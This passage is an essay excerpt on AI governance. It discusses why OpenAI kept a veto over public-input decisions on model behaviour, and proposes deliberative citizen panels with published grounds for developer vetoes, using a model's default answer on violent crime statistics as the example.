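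OpenAI kept a veto mainly because people judged single answers without seeing the wider risks. Someone may reasonably like a political message written for her, but a campaign that sends millions of such messages could manipulate an election. Reviewers also considered whether a model could reliably infer a user's intentions, which participants had no way to know. These are good reasons not to be bound by a quick survey of a thousand people, but weaker reasons to reject a slower process in which participants hear about the risks from experts and discuss them before deciding. Huang and colleagues suggest adding discussion to their method.

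A developer could keep a veto and still move to level 2 by publishing in advance the grounds for a veto, such as illegality, technical impossibility or conflict with the evidence. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for giving up power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders, they can't easily avoid it, and the stakes are high enough to justify doing so. A model's default answer on violent crime may meet those conditions, because it affects voters and victims who never asked for it.

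A developer could pay 100 randomly chosen people to spend a weekend considering that default, with criminologists explaining both series to them. The participants would then decide which kind of crime a one-line answer should describe when the user hasn't specified one, and whether the answer must always name its measure. If the developer rejected their rule, it would have to show which of its published grounds for rejection applied.
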